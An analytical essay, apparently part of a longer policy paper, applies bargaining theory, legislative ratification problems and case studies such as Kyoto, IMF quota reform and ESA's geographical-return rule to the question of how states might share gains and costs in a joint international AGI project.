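Most of the theory comes from the study of war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states fight when they could agree on the likely result beforehand and avoid the losses. In one example, two states bargain over \$100, and either can start a war that costs each of them \$20 and gives the winner the full \$100. If each has an even chance of winning, war is worth \$30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than \$30. But if each feels certain of winning, war seems worth \$80 to each, and no split of \$100 can satisfy both.

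Two fully rational governments with the same information should reach the same estimate, so Fearon asks what stops them from sharing what they know. Each has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get better terms, which makes its claims hard to believe. It may also need to hide its strength, as Japan did before the war of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about even. Japan knew much more about both armies, but it could not justify its estimate to Russia without endangering its plan of attack. A state with an unusually good unreleased model would have a similar problem, because the evidence that would justify a larger share could also help rivals copy the model.

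Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no bargaining procedure can fully overcome this kind of secrecy. Suppose one state is considering buying out another's AI programme. Each privately knows what the programme is worth to it, and neither can be sure that the buyer values it more than the seller does. If both are free to refuse and no outsider adds money, no procedure can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer does value it more. For example, if each state's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, even the best procedure misses every sale in which the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by less than 25. The theorem doesn't apply when everyone already knows that a deal is worthwhile, so strong evidence that a race would be destructive could help even if states kept their other secrets.

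Some goods seem impossible to divide, such as a throne or the right to host a project's only data centre. Fearon thinks states can usually solve this with side payments or by drawing lots, as Mafia families apparently did for construction contracts. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that whatever each side's odds in a fight, both would do better with a lottery at the same odds, because they would avoid the losses from fighting. The underlying problem, he argues, is that the loser may not accept the result.

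States can fail to agree even when they share every estimate. Suppose a joint project gradually strengthens its host. If the project broke up now, the host would have a 40 percent chance of winning the race that followed. If it broke up in a few years, the host's chance would be 70 percent. The prize is worth 100, but racing would destroy 20 percent of it. If the partner leaves now, it can expect 60 percent of the remaining 80, or 48. If it stays, the host will later be able to insist on 70 percent of 80, or 56, which leaves the partner at most 44. The partner therefore leaves, even though the host would promise it 50 to stay, because nobody could hold the host to that promise once it had become stronger.

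If states are patient enough for the early years to matter little, Powell shows that bargaining breaks down when:

Δ(1 − d) > d

Here Δ is the rise in the stronger side's chance of winning, and d is the fraction of the prize that fighting destroys. If d is 0.2, a rise of more than 25 percentage points is enough. AGI could shift power by far more than that, and payments in chips or know-how could add to the shift. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's account to the period before advanced AI and also treats commitment problems as the greater danger.

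### How much optimism can a deal survive?

Suppose the Leader and the Challenger are dividing a prize that only one of them could win by racing. Let p₁ and p₂ be each state's estimate of its own chance, and c the fraction of the prize that racing destroys. Each state will accept a share only if it is at least as good as what it expects from the race. If they care only about the average amount they receive, a deal is possible when:

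(p₁ + p₂)(1 − c) ≤ 1

The Leader puts its chance at 70 percent and the Challenger its own at 50 percent, so the estimates add up to 120 percent.

| Part of the prize that racing destroys | Leader needs | Challenger needs | Total | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63% | 45% | 108% | No |
| 20% | 56% | 40% | 96% | Yes |
| 30% | 49% | 35% | 84% | Yes |

The deal is possible if racing would destroy at least a sixth of the prize. The risk of disaster counts towards that sixth if the joint project would avoid it. The 15 percent risk of losing control in Roussel and colleagues' model would almost be enough by itself.

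The condition doesn't depend on the size of the prize. Even if the Leader expects AGI to be worth ten times as much as the Challenger does, they can still agree on percentages, because a larger prize raises the value of the race and of the deal by the same proportion.

Whether a deal is possible also depends on what the loser of a race would get. *Bargaining with Optimism* (Yildiz 2010) reviews work on lawsuits which finds that winner-take-all rules magnify the effect of optimism. If the runner-up in an AGI race would still get 30 percent of whatever was left, the Leader would expect 58 percent and the Challenger 50 percent, before counting any destruction. A deal would then be possible if racing destroyed as little as about 7 percent of the prize.

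Two sides can each be optimistic about their prospects even when they have the same information. In *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997), 98 business students negotiated in pairs, with one student suing the other for \$100,000 over a road accident. Both read the same 27 pages of evidence. They had half an hour to settle, and every five minutes of delay cost each of them \$5,000 in legal fees. If they failed, a judge's decision would apply, and both students predicted that decision before negotiating. Their predictions were \$6,562 apart on average in pairs that settled and \$41,800 apart in pairs that did not.

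Pairs were more likely to settle if they listed the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. Only 4 percent of these pairs failed to settle, compared with 35 percent of the others, though the groups were small (23 and 26 pairs). In earlier experiments by members of the same team, warning people about the bias had no effect, because they expected it in their opponents and thought themselves immune. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) also reviews a field study of contract talks between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, which suggests that experienced negotiators have the same bias.

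People also judge their own contributions generously. In a study that Babcock and colleagues describe, one person had worked seven hours for \$25 and another had worked ten. Participants thought the ten hours deserved \$35.24 if they had done the work themselves, and \$30.29 if the other person had. Governments that agreed to pay by contribution could therefore still disagree widely about the amounts. It would take little effort to have each delegation write down the weaknesses of its own programme before talks began.

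### Waiting to be proved right

Optimistic states may also put off a deal they could reach today. If each expects new evidence to support its claims, each expects the other to accept less next year. In the models Yildiz reviews, waiting for the other side to learn can waste about 17 percent of the total gains, and waiting for a deadline can waste about half. When the parties are learning, they agree once new evidence comes too slowly to be worth waiting for. That could take a long time in AI, where companies release new models every few months and each release gives somebody a reason to wait for the next.

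Lasting optimism can speed up agreement. In *Bargaining Without a Common Prior*, Yildiz proves that two parties will agree immediately if both are sure to stay optimistic for long enough. Their optimism would leave so little room for a later deal that neither could gain much by waiting. But the main result is for parties with no outside options, so it gives little reason to expect immediate agreement with a state that could build AGI alone.

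### How far apart the forecasts are

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) cites a February 2025 median forecast from the forecasting site Metaculus that the first general AI system would arrive in mid-2030. By late July 2026, the Metaculus median was October 2032. The forecast date became more than two years later in about a year and a half, and many treaties take longer than that to negotiate.

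Researchers have given much later dates. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 of them. Their combined forecast was an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. The survey is old for a fast-moving field, but the 69-year gap between the answers to two similar questions shows the risk in drafting a treaty that pays out "when AGI arrives".

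Estimates of the economic gains differ even more. The economist Daron Acemoglu calculated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity by no more than about 0.7 percent over ten years. MacAskill and Moorhouse think advanced AI will probably bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. A century of progress at the historical rate would make average incomes about 2.7 times as high, although they expect the effect to take longer to spread through the economy. Part of this gap comes from different assumptions about what companies will build, since Acemoglu was not estimating the effects of AGI.

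States can divide uncertain gains by percentages, but they still have to pay for the project up front. A state that must contribute 20 in return for a tenth of the proceeds would agree if it expected proceeds of 1,000 and refuse if it expected 100.

### Trading on the disagreement

Suppose the project promises the Supplier 100 on the day AGI arrives. The Supplier expects that to be in 2045, while the Leader expects 2030. At 5 percent interest, the promise is worth this much in 2026:

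- To the Supplier: 100/1.05¹⁹, or about 40
- To the Leader: 100/1.05⁴, or about 82

If the Leader buys the claim for 60 in cash, each state gains about 20 by its own estimate, so the two states need not settle which of them is right. The purchase will prove a good investment for the Leader if AGI arrives within about ten years and a bad one if it takes longer.

An expected date is only a rough guide to the right price. A state that gives equal chances to 2030 and 2060 also expects 2045 on average, but it should value the claim at about 51, because gains that come 15 years early add more to the value than gains that come 15 years late take away. The sale also leaves the Supplier with less to lose by quitting the project once it has its cash, so the Leader would be wise to pay in instalments as the Supplier delivers its machines.

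States that disagree about the size of the gains can trade in a similar way. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the windfall clause, under which a company promises in advance to give away part of its profits if they reach a substantial fraction of the world's output. A joint project could include the same kind of promise in its agreement on shares. Suppose the Leader sees a 2 percent chance of an extra gain of 1,000, and the Supplier sees a 30 percent chance. Promising the Supplier a tenth of that gain costs the Leader 2 by its own estimate and is worth 30 by the Supplier's. If the Leader were the more optimistic, it could keep the extra gain and pay the Supplier a larger fixed sum instead.

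Disagreement about who would win a race is harder to use in a deal, because a joint project prevents the race that would settle it. The members would need something else to bet on. Suppose the Leader thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning a race, and the Challenger thinks its own chance is 50 percent. They agree to an independent test of their models before merging their programmes, and each thinks its chances in the test are the same as in a race. The winner will receive 85 percent of the project's gains and the loser 15 percent, so the Leader expects 64 percent and the Challenger 50 percent. If racing would destroy 10 percent of the prize, they would expect only 63 and 45 percent from a race, so both would accept the deal. No fixed split could satisfy both, because 63 and 45 add up to more than 100.

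The test would have to waste much less than the race it replaced, and such a large reward would tempt both states to cut corners. The loser might also refuse to stay for 15 percent. Still, there is some precedent in the high-low contracts Yıldız describes, in which the two sides in a lawsuit go to trial but agree in advance on a minimum and a maximum payment. Each can bet on its own view of the case without risking an extreme result. Yıldız's *Bargaining over Risky Assets* shows more generally that, even when the parties' expectations differ, immediate agreement is always a possible equilibrium if they can write contracts that produce every efficient division of the risks.

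Adjustable shares might also keep states in a project after they change their minds about AI. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects governments to revise their views of AI's risks and benefits faster than in other policy areas, and so to want a way out of any agreement. For a treaty that limits computing power, Finke recommends requiring four months' notice of withdrawal. A member whose share rose automatically when AGI proved more valuable than expected would have less reason to withdraw.

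### Sharing before anyone knows who will win

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the best time to agree on shares is before the winner is known. The United States and China could each promise that, if it reached superintelligence first, it would respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They say a state would value a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's power and resources more than a 20 percent chance of controlling everything. The expected share is the same in both cases, but the first gains matter most to a state that might otherwise have nothing.

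This preference for certainty can leave a lot of room for a deal. Suppose each state's benefit grows with the square root of what it receives, and the prize is 100. A 20 percent chance of winning everything is then worth the same as a sure 4, and an 80 percent chance is worth the same as a sure 64. A deal could give each state its sure amount and leave 32 to divide, even if racing destroyed nothing. With the earlier estimates of 70 and 50 percent, the sure amounts are 49 and 25, so a deal would be possible despite both states' optimism.

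Agreement on shares becomes harder as it becomes clearer who will win the race. A state with a 95 percent chance of winning would accept no less than 90 percent of the gains, and one that had already won would have no selfish reason to share. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want states to negotiate early. They add that a smaller share could be worth more in absolute terms if cooperation safely produced great abundance.

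A government that mainly wants to dominate its rivals might prefer a 20 percent chance of winning to a guaranteed fifth of the world's resources, because the guaranteed share wouldn't give it dominance and winning might. Its leaders might not say so until they had pulled ahead.

### Would the winner pay?

MacAskill and Moorhouse assume a binding agreement, but it is hard to see who would enforce one against a state with superintelligence. Finke expects great powers in an AI agreement to comply mainly to protect their reputations. But a good reputation is especially valuable if states with advanced AI still gain from trading with states that lack it, which Finke considers uncertain.

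Even a small chance of default can ruin a deal. When racing would destroy 20 percent of the prize, the Leader needs 56 and can promise the Challenger at most 44. The Challenger needs 40, so to accept that offer it must be at least 91 percent sure that the Leader will pay. If the Leader paid half of the 44 in advance, the Challenger would need to be only 82 percent sure of receiving the rest. But the Leader would have to find that money before AGI had generated any income, and the Challenger could take it and race anyway.

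The weaker states could also keep control of something the winner would need, such as replacement chips or some of the machines that run the model. That would protect them only until the winner could replace it, which a superintelligent system might help it do. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that new technology for enforcing treaties could make promises more credible. The technology would have to be ready and trusted by both sides before one of them won.

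A state that expects AGI late can avoid much of this risk by selling its claim to the likely winner for cash. A state that expects AGI soon would find this harder. If that state expected to receive 100 in 2030 and fully trusted the winner to pay, it would want at least 82 for its claim, or at least 41 if it saw only a 50% chance that the winner would pay.

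## How much will legislatures and voters let a government pay?

A government that agrees to buy another state's claim, or to pay it for joining, usually needs its legislature to provide the money. In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, Putnam (1988) calls this kind of bargaining a two-level game, because negotiators bargain with each other and each must then get the deal ratified at home. The deals that a country would ratify are its "win-set". Ratification can be a formal vote or any other support the deal needs, such as the cooperation of trade unions.

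If the countries' sets of ratifiable deals don't overlap, no agreement is possible. But a government with a small set can demand better terms by saying that its legislature would reject anything less. The economist Thomas Schelling made this point in 1960, and political scientists now call it the Schelling conjecture. During talks over the Panama Canal in the 1970s, the US secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that 67 senators would have to accept the treaty.

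### What a legislature can demand in the three-state example

The core gives the Leader between 50 and 60. Suppose the Leader's legislature rejects anything under 58. The Challenger and the Supplier then share at most 42, although a stable division could otherwise have given them up to 50. If the states had been about to settle on the centre of the core, 56⅔–16⅔–26⅔, the Leader could ask each of the others to give up ⅔. The result, 58–16–26, is still stable.

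If the legislature insists on more than 60, the other two states get less than the 40 they could make together, so no division is both ratifiable and stable.

The other states' legislatures may also set minimums. If the Challenger's demands at least 15 and the Supplier's at least 28, the three minimums add up to 101, but the project makes only 100. No division can then meet all three, although the core contains divisions that meet each one separately.

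The voting rule can decide whether a deal is possible. Suppose the smallest shares that the Leader's senators would accept are spread evenly from 50 to 65. A deal that needs a simple majority must then give the Leader 57½, and one that needs two thirds must give it 60, the most the core allows. If the senators' minimums ran up to 66, a two-thirds vote would require 60⅔, and no stable division could pass under that rule.

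Putnam expects self-sufficient countries such as the United States to ratify a narrower range of deals, because most of their citizens lose little if talks fail. The Leader's legislature may therefore be the hardest to satisfy. A dictatorship can ratify almost anything its ruler wants, so it can't easily refuse a concession by saying its legislature would reject it.

### When tied hands don't help

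Later models found that the advantage depends on what the negotiators know. Keisuke Iida's *When and How Do Domestic Constraints Matter?* (1993) finds that domestic constraints may or may not strengthen a negotiator, but that they endanger ratification only when the negotiators don't know what would pass at home.

The three-state example shows why sensible negotiators might run that risk. Suppose the Challenger and the Supplier make the Leader one final offer. They know only that the minimum the Leader's legislature will accept is equally likely to be anywhere from 54 to 60. If the offer fails, the Challenger and the Supplier can still make 40 together.

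| Offer to the Leader | Chance of ratification | Average gain for the other two |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 17% | 0.8 |
| 57 | 50% | 1.5 |
| 59 | 83% | 0.8 |
| 60 | 100% | 0 |

Their best offer is 57, which fails half the time, even though all three states know that 60 would pass. The Leader's legislature gains nothing from its firmness if the others underestimate it.

Doubt about ratification can also raise the price of a deal. If the Supplier needs 20 on average and would get nothing after a failed vote, it must ask for 25 when the chance of ratification is 80 percent. Putnam notes that the Supplier would have a reason to exaggerate its doubts.

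Ahmer Tarar's *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints* (2001) covers the case in which both negotiators face a legislature. A negotiator with a tight constraint gets a better deal if the other side's constraint is low or medium. With incomplete information, the opposite can happen. Iida (1996) finds that constraints on both sides lead to relatively equal outcomes. Asking legislators before the talks what they would accept may not help, because it gives them a reason to vote strategically, which tightens the constraint.

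Voters can also choose a leader who finds it easier to walk away from a deal. *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) models hawkish and dovish leaders who may have to renegotiate an agreement after an election, where hawks have more leverage. But if voters choose candidates based on their expected future actions, hawks may turn down deals that would benefit both sides, and in extreme cases they accept worse deals than doves would.

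These models mostly concern how states divide a gain. A legislature that caps its state's contribution to a joint AGI project may shift the cost to other members if the budget is fixed, or make the project smaller if it isn't.

### A unanimous Senate before Kyoto

In 1997 governments were negotiating the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty that was to set emissions limits for rich countries but not for developing ones. On 25 July the US Senate passed the Byrd–Hagel resolution by 95 votes to 0 (Voteview, *105th Congress > Senate > Vote 205*).

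The U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997) set two conditions for any climate agreement the United States might sign. The agreement had to include new, scheduled commitments for developing countries in the same period as those for developed countries, and it could not seriously harm the American economy. The resolution expressed the Senate's opinion and did not bind the president, but a treaty needed 67 Senate votes and no senator had voted against the resolution.

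By Schelling's reasoning, a constraint this public and unanimous should have given American negotiators great leverage. Byrd (1998), in *Global Climate Change*, told the Senate that senators had even joined the US delegation. But the countries in the talks had also constrained themselves, by agreeing in 1995 to exempt developing countries from new commitments. They finished the protocol on 11 December 1997 without the commitments the Senate wanted, and the United States never ratified it.

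The objection to exempting China and India also resembles a concern about relative gains. The resolution's preamble names both countries and warns of trade disadvantages for the United States. The economic condition outlasted the Senate's opposition to emissions limits. A 2005 resolution supported mandatory limits but kept a similar condition, according to *Kyoto Anniversary* by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which opposed the protocol.

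### Six billion dollars promised, two billion paid

The Green Climate Fund pays for climate projects in developing countries, so contributions to it resemble the transfers in the climate simulations. In 2014, the United States pledged \$3 billion over four years. It paid \$500 million in March 2016 and another \$500 million in January 2017, the month President Obama left office. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. International Climate Finance* (2023) reports that the money came from a general State Department account and that the first Trump administration paid nothing.

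President Biden's administration announced another \$1 billion for the Green Climate Fund in April 2023 and made a new pledge of \$3 billion that December (World Resources Institute, *United States Announces $3 Billion Pledge to Green Climate Fund*, 2023). According to NRDC's *US International Climate Finance Fails Again to Meet Moment*, Congress set aside nothing specifically for the fund in the spending bills for 2022 and 2023, though it let the administration use money from other budget lines.

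*US rescinds UN climate fund pledges* (Argus Media, 2025) reports that the two presidents pledged about \$6 billion in total, of which the United States delivered \$2 billion. The second Trump administration cancelled the rest in a note dated 27 January 2025, quoted in *Trump rescinds $4B in US pledges for UN climate fund* (Mathiesen, 2025). On 8 January 2026, the administration withdrew the United States from the fund.

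If the Supplier expected the same record, it would value a promise of 20 at less than 7. A promise worth 20 to it would have to be for 60, twice the most the Supplier can get in the core.

The fund was better prepared than some recipients might be. The Green Climate Fund (2026) said it had fully financed all its approved projects, worth \$19.3 billion, from money it already held. A joint AGI project could likewise start only work it could already pay for, though this would be difficult if it needed a \$200 billion machine.

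### Five years for a reform that cost nothing extra

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries in financial trouble. Each member's quota determines its contribution and most of its voting power. In December 2010 the members agreed to double the quotas and shift about 6 percent of the total towards emerging economies. China and Brazil gained votes, so the reform was partly a side payment to keep rising powers like them committed to the IMF.

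Changing the IMF's rules required approval from three fifths of the members, holding 85 percent of the votes. The United States had 16.74 percent, enough to block a change alone. The Congressional Research Service's *IMF Quota and Governance Reforms* (2015) explains that the total American commitment would not rise, because the government would move \$56.7 billion from a separate IMF credit line into its quota. Opponents in Congress still argued that the IMF had enough money and that emerging economies might use their votes against Western policies.

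In 2014, senators tried to pass the 2010 IMF reform with aid for Ukraine, but Congress dropped it from the final bill. Congress approved the reform on 18 December 2015 (Montanino, *Here's Why Congress' Decision to Ratify IMF Reform is Important*, 2015). The spending bill that contained it also required the Treasury to seek an end to an exemption that let the IMF make large loans to countries with doubtful debts. Congress thus used its vote to get something that had not been part of the 2010 bargain. The reform took effect on 26 January 2016 (IMF, *Historic Quota and Governance Reforms Become Effective*, 2016), more than five years after the members had agreed on it.

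Congress is now delaying another increase. IMF governors approved a 50 percent rise in quotas, worth \$320 billion, in December 2023. By late October 2025, 132 members with 72.78 percent of the quotas had consented, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent Under the 16th GRQ*. The Trump administration supports the increase, but Lawder reported for Reuters that Congress left it out of a spending bill in March 2026. In May the IMF extended the deadline for consent to 15 November, according to its *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas*.

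Putnam would call this an involuntary defection, in which a government wants to keep its promise but can't win approval for it at home. Cancelling the climate pledges was a voluntary defection, because a new president chose not to pay. A joint project would need different protection against each. Penalties might deter a government from breaking its promise, but they would do little if its legislature had never agreed to pay.

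### Would a treaty make payments safer?

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations and treaties, according to the World Resources Institute's *The United States Withdraws from the UNFCCC* (2026). They included the UN's 1992 climate convention, which the Senate had approved unanimously, according to The New Arab's *Trump withdraws US from key climate treaty, deepening pullback*. The two-thirds Senate vote required to join the convention did not stop a later president from ordering the country out of it.

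Even with a treaty in force, an American government that promised annual payments would usually need Congress to appropriate them, and Congress could later cancel the money. In the Rescissions Act of 2025, it cancelled about \$8 billion of foreign aid that it had already approved.

| Legal route | Who must agree | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| US treaty | Two thirds of the Senate | 34 senators can block it, and a president may later leave |
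| US agreement passed as a law | Both houses of Congress | Legislators may add conditions |
| US executive agreement | The president, within existing law | The next president can end it |
| US appropriation | Both houses, usually every year | Congress can refuse, delay or take money back |
| EU agreement | Member governments and usually the European Parliament | National parliaments must also ratify if it covers national powers |
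| Agreement in a parliamentary system | Usually a majority that the government controls | The majority may change |

Congress has sometimes limited its own power to change a deal. After it refused to carry out part of a 1960s trade agreement, other governments became wary of bargaining with the United States. A 1974 law therefore guaranteed a yes-or-no vote on future trade agreements. It also set up committees through which industries could influence the talks before they ended. States negotiating an AGI project could ask for the same guarantee before revealing the smallest share of the project they would accept.

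A deal can fail at more stages in the European Union, but these stages may strengthen its negotiators. Sophie Meunier and her co-authors attribute the EU's frequent successes in trade talks with the United States to its unusual institutions. Koenig and Slapin (2004) examine whether the parliaments that must ratify changes to the EU's own treaties provide similar strength. In talks on an AGI project, a sceptical national parliament could help the EU get a larger share but could also hold up the payment of every other member's share.

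### Which payments pass most easily?

Putnam argues that negotiators should value a side payment by how much it improves the chance of ratification, not by its total value to the country that receives it. President Carter's White House offered public works and other inducements to win wavering senators' votes for the Panama Canal treaties. In the Supplier's parliament, a payment of 20 that goes entirely to one company's shareholders may win fewer votes than a payment of 15 that supports jobs in several regions.

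The paying state may find it easiest to make payments that nobody has to present as transfers. For example, if the Supplier collects its 20 through the price of its machines, the Leader's legislature may have to approve only the 5 that goes to the Challenger. Contracts won at home also give work to the legislature's own voters, which is one reason several joint projects have divided work by national share.

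Model access and chip exports need even less approval. The US executive branch handled both the chip deals of 2025 and the suspension of Anthropic's models in 2026. A recipient would get model access or chips sooner than cash from Congress, but could lose them just as quickly.

Equity in the project might last longer than yearly payments, because legislatures would not have to vote on it every year if each member received its shares at the start. Legislators could still object to the loss of control, as the five-year fight over IMF votes suggests. A government would also need money to buy shares from private AI companies.

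Offering more than one form of payment can also help when legislators disagree. Suppose 45 percent of them would vote for a deal that pays in equity but not one that pays in cash, and another 45 percent would do the reverse. If the remaining 10 percent would accept either, either version would pass with 55 percent, and the negotiators could choose whichever the other states preferred. Putnam uses the same arithmetic to show that a divided country can reach agreements more easily than a united one.

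The Bonn summit of 1978 is his main example. West Germany promised extra spending worth 1 percent of its national income, Japan promised to aim for faster growth, and the United States promised to lift its controls on oil prices. In each country an influential minority already wanted the policy but could not get it adopted without foreign pressure. The governments kept almost all of these promises. A payment that part of the Leader's own government already favours, such as shared safety research, might win approval for the same reason.

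### Do voters object to paying foreigners?

Voters in rich countries may be more generous than their governments assume. In *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies* (2025), Adrien Fabre, Thomas Douenne and Linus Mattauch surveyed 8,000 people in France, Germany, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. They described a plan to cap the world's emissions, sell permits to pollute and share the revenue equally among all the world's adults. They told respondents that the plan would leave the average person in their country worse off. About three quarters of the Europeans and just over half of the Americans supported it.

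People may give generous answers to look good, so the researchers also used a list experiment. Participants said only how many policies on a list they supported, and some of the lists included the plan. Nobody had to reveal an opinion on the plan, but the researchers could estimate support for it by comparing the answers for lists with and without it. They found no sign that people had exaggerated their support.

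But the plan would mainly help poor people. Many side payments in a joint AGI project would go to rich countries such as the Netherlands, where ASML is based, or to a rival such as China. Voters who would give up money to reduce poverty might see no reason to give it to the Netherlands. Narrow American support might also be enough for a simple majority but not for a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

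Support in surveys may not survive a campaign against the payments. A survey describes a policy once, in neutral words, but opponents of a real transfer would have months to link it to job losses or a military threat. Putnam finds that political controversy often draws in people who don't worry much about a deal failing, as seems to have happened over the Panama Canal. President Woodrow Wilson toured the United States in 1919 to build public support for the Treaty of Versailles, but the Senate still rejected it.

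Foreign negotiators can try to win over the opposition directly. In 1977 the IMF's demands for spending cuts in Italy angered trade unions and left-wing parties. The IMF's negotiator met them and added long-term investment to the proposal without dropping the cuts. The Communist Party supported the new version at first, but its factions later quarrelled and the support collapsed.

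## What happened when states divided work by national share in ESA, Airbus and the F-35?

Juste retour, also called geographical return, is the rule that each state in a joint project receives contracts in proportion to what it pays in. The European Space Agency (ESA) applies the rule formally. Airbus and several fighter-aircraft programmes have divided work by other kinds of national share, while the F-35 programme made companies compete for it.

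Contracts are an inefficient way to move a large gain from one state to another, because a company spends most of the price on doing the work. If the three-state project wanted to give the Supplier 20 in contracts instead of cash, and the Supplier's companies kept 10 percent of each contract as profit, it would have to award them contracts for 200, twice what the whole project is worth. Counting the benefit of new jobs and know-how would lower that figure, but it would probably still be too high. Work shares are better suited to the smaller task of assuring a government that its taxpayers are not subsidising another state's industry.

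### How ESA calculates a fair return

About 20 percent of ESA members' contributions pays for mandatory activities, mainly science, and each state's share of this funding depends on its national income. The remaining 80 percent or so pays for optional programmes, such as rockets and telecommunications, which states fund according to their interest. In both cases, the value of the work each country's industry does should match what the country paid.

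The formula comes from ESA's founding convention, whose industrial rules the Japanese space agency reproduces in JAXA's *Annex V*. A state's return coefficient is:

its share of the value of all contracts ÷ its share of all contributions

Ideally every state's coefficient, its share of contracts divided by its share of funding, would be 1. At the ministers' meeting in November 2025, Germany pledged €5.07 billion of ESA's €22.07 billion, or 23 percent (Payload, *ESA Secures Record Funding Levels at 2025 Council of Ministers*, 2025). Suppose ESA then awarded €20 billion in contracts and German companies won €4.2 billion, or 21 percent. Germany's coefficient would be 0.21/0.23, or about 0.91. To raise it to 0.98, ESA would have to move another €300 million of work to Germany.

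ESA also weights each contract by its technological interest, so that a state can't be given routine work in place of more advanced work. If €1 billion of Germany's contracts were routine and counted for half, Germany would have €3.7 billion out of a weighted total of €19.5 billion, and its coefficient would fall to 0.83.

The convention set the minimum coefficient at 0.8 for the first three years. ESA's council can change the minimum for each later three-year period but can never set it below 0.8. ESA's *Industrial policy and geographical distribution* gives 0.98 as an example of the target. If a state's coefficient is below the minimum at a three-yearly review, the director general has a year to correct the imbalance under the normal contract rules. If the imbalance remains after that year, correcting it takes precedence over those rules.

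In practice, every member gets a return of between 0.9 and 0.95 over five years, according to European Spaceflight's *ESA Director General Reaffirms Geo-Return Policy as “Fundamental”*. This figure can't be the convention's coefficient, which compares a state's share of contracts with its share of contributions. Both sets of shares add up to 100 percent, so if one state's coefficient is below 1, another's must be above 1. The figure may be a guaranteed minimum, or it may compare contracts with payments before ESA deducts its running costs.

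A country's surplus in one programme can't make up for its deficit in another. ESA therefore often specifies which countries' companies may bid, and it audits companies to decide which country they belong to. The auditors check where a company has its registered office, where it makes decisions and does research, and where the work takes place. An AGI project would need similar audits, since many AI companies have their headquarters in one country and their computers in another.

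### What the rule buys

The United Kingdom shows how seriously governments take the coefficient. In 2022 British organisations received 93p in contracts for every £1 the country paid in after overheads. A joint UK-ESA task force then sought more work for them. By the end of 2024 they had won £844 million of contracts against an expected £732 million, and the return had risen to 99p, according to the British government's *Record UK contract wins through European Space Agency* (2025). Because the members' shares add up to 100 percent, the UK's gain lowered the other countries' combined return.

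Governments have continued to fund ESA, pledging a record €22.3 billion in November 2025, 17 percent more after inflation than at the 2022 meeting (ESA 2025). Payload's figures, which slightly predate that final count, show that 24 of 27 countries raised their contributions.

| Country | Pledge in 2022 (€ billion) | Pledge in 2025 (€ billion) | Share of the 2025 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 3.48 | 5.07 | 23% |
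| France | 3.14 | 3.60 | 16% |
| Italy | 3.06 | 3.46 | 16% |
| Spain | 0.92 | 1.85 | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 1.88 | 1.71 | 8% |
| Poland | 0.19 | 0.73 | 3% |

Eurospace's *Towards an evolution of the ESA Geographical Return*, a position paper from the space industry's trade association, credits the rule with creating the European space sector and guaranteeing its public funding. Eurospace's members depend on these contracts, so they have a reason to favor the rule. The pledges are consistent with Eurospace's view but don't prove it, because ministers were also worried about security and dependence on American space services. The UK cut its pledge by 9 percent just after its return had improved, so a fair return was evidently not enough to keep its contribution growing.

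ESA's optional programmes may matter as much as the coefficient. States that care about a programme can pay for most of it without requiring others to contribute. According to ESA's *Subscription to optional programmes at the CM25* (2025), France is paying 53 percent of a new programme to support Ariane 6, Europe's largest rocket, while the UK and Poland are paying nothing.

Voluntary funding can fall short. ESA's members covered only 79 percent of the €3.8 billion proposed for human and robotic exploration. If an AGI project made safety research optional, its members could free-ride on one another. ESA avoids this problem for space science by making every member pay.

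### What it costs

Choosing suppliers by nationality sometimes means turning down better ones. Advanced Television's *ESA contemplates major rule change* (2024) reports that main contractors have frequently had to pick subcontractors from a specific country, and that people often cite this as a cause of delays. The Belfer Center at Harvard says ESA's national-share rule protects established national companies.

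Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, reached a similar conclusion in his 2024 report for the EU on European competitiveness. The report recommends abolishing geographical return in the short term, according to European Spaceflight's *EU Report Advocates for Scrapping ESA Geo-Return Policy*. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Space industry* summarises the complaint that a rule meant to help states with weaker industries prevents ESA from choosing the cheapest supplier.

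Critics of dividing work by national share most often cite Ariane 6, which first flew in 2024, about four years late. In January 2023, ESA rejected the link between work shares and the rocket's problems (de Selding 2023, *ESA relaxes prove-it-first requirement for small launchers*). Neither side can easily prove its case. Companies that ESA didn't invite to bid never named a price, so nobody knows what the rocket would have cost with freely chosen suppliers.

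Defence economists have a rough rule that the total development cost of an international project grows with the square root of the number of partners. Four partners would together pay twice what one country would pay alone. If they split the bill equally, each would pay half of what it would alone. But a partner that bore more than half of the bill would save money by working alone. By this rule, splitting the work is a good deal for states of similar size but a bad one for a state much larger than the others, which is roughly the Leader's position in compute.

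The three-state project could not lose much value to waste either. If dividing the work by nationality reduced the full project's worth from 100 to 95, but left the worth of each two-state project unchanged, only a 55–15–25 division would keep every state and pair from leaving. If the loss were any greater, at least one state or pair would do better by leaving, however the gains were divided.

### Letting the money follow the contracts

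ESA has decided to loosen the rule without abolishing it. In December 2024 a group of officials and industry representatives advised it to simplify the accounts and track returns in fewer categories. According to de Selding's *Placing new emphasis on competitiveness, ESA to relax GEO return rules*, main contractors will first be able to build the best team they can, then change subcontractors later if necessary.

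The test case is the European Launcher Challenge, a competition to develop new rockets. European Spaceflight reports that companies can form teams freely, and that governments are then supposed to adjust their contributions to match the results. If Italian companies won a tenth of the work, Italy would be asked for a tenth of the money. This reverses juste retour, under which a state pays first and its companies then get the work.

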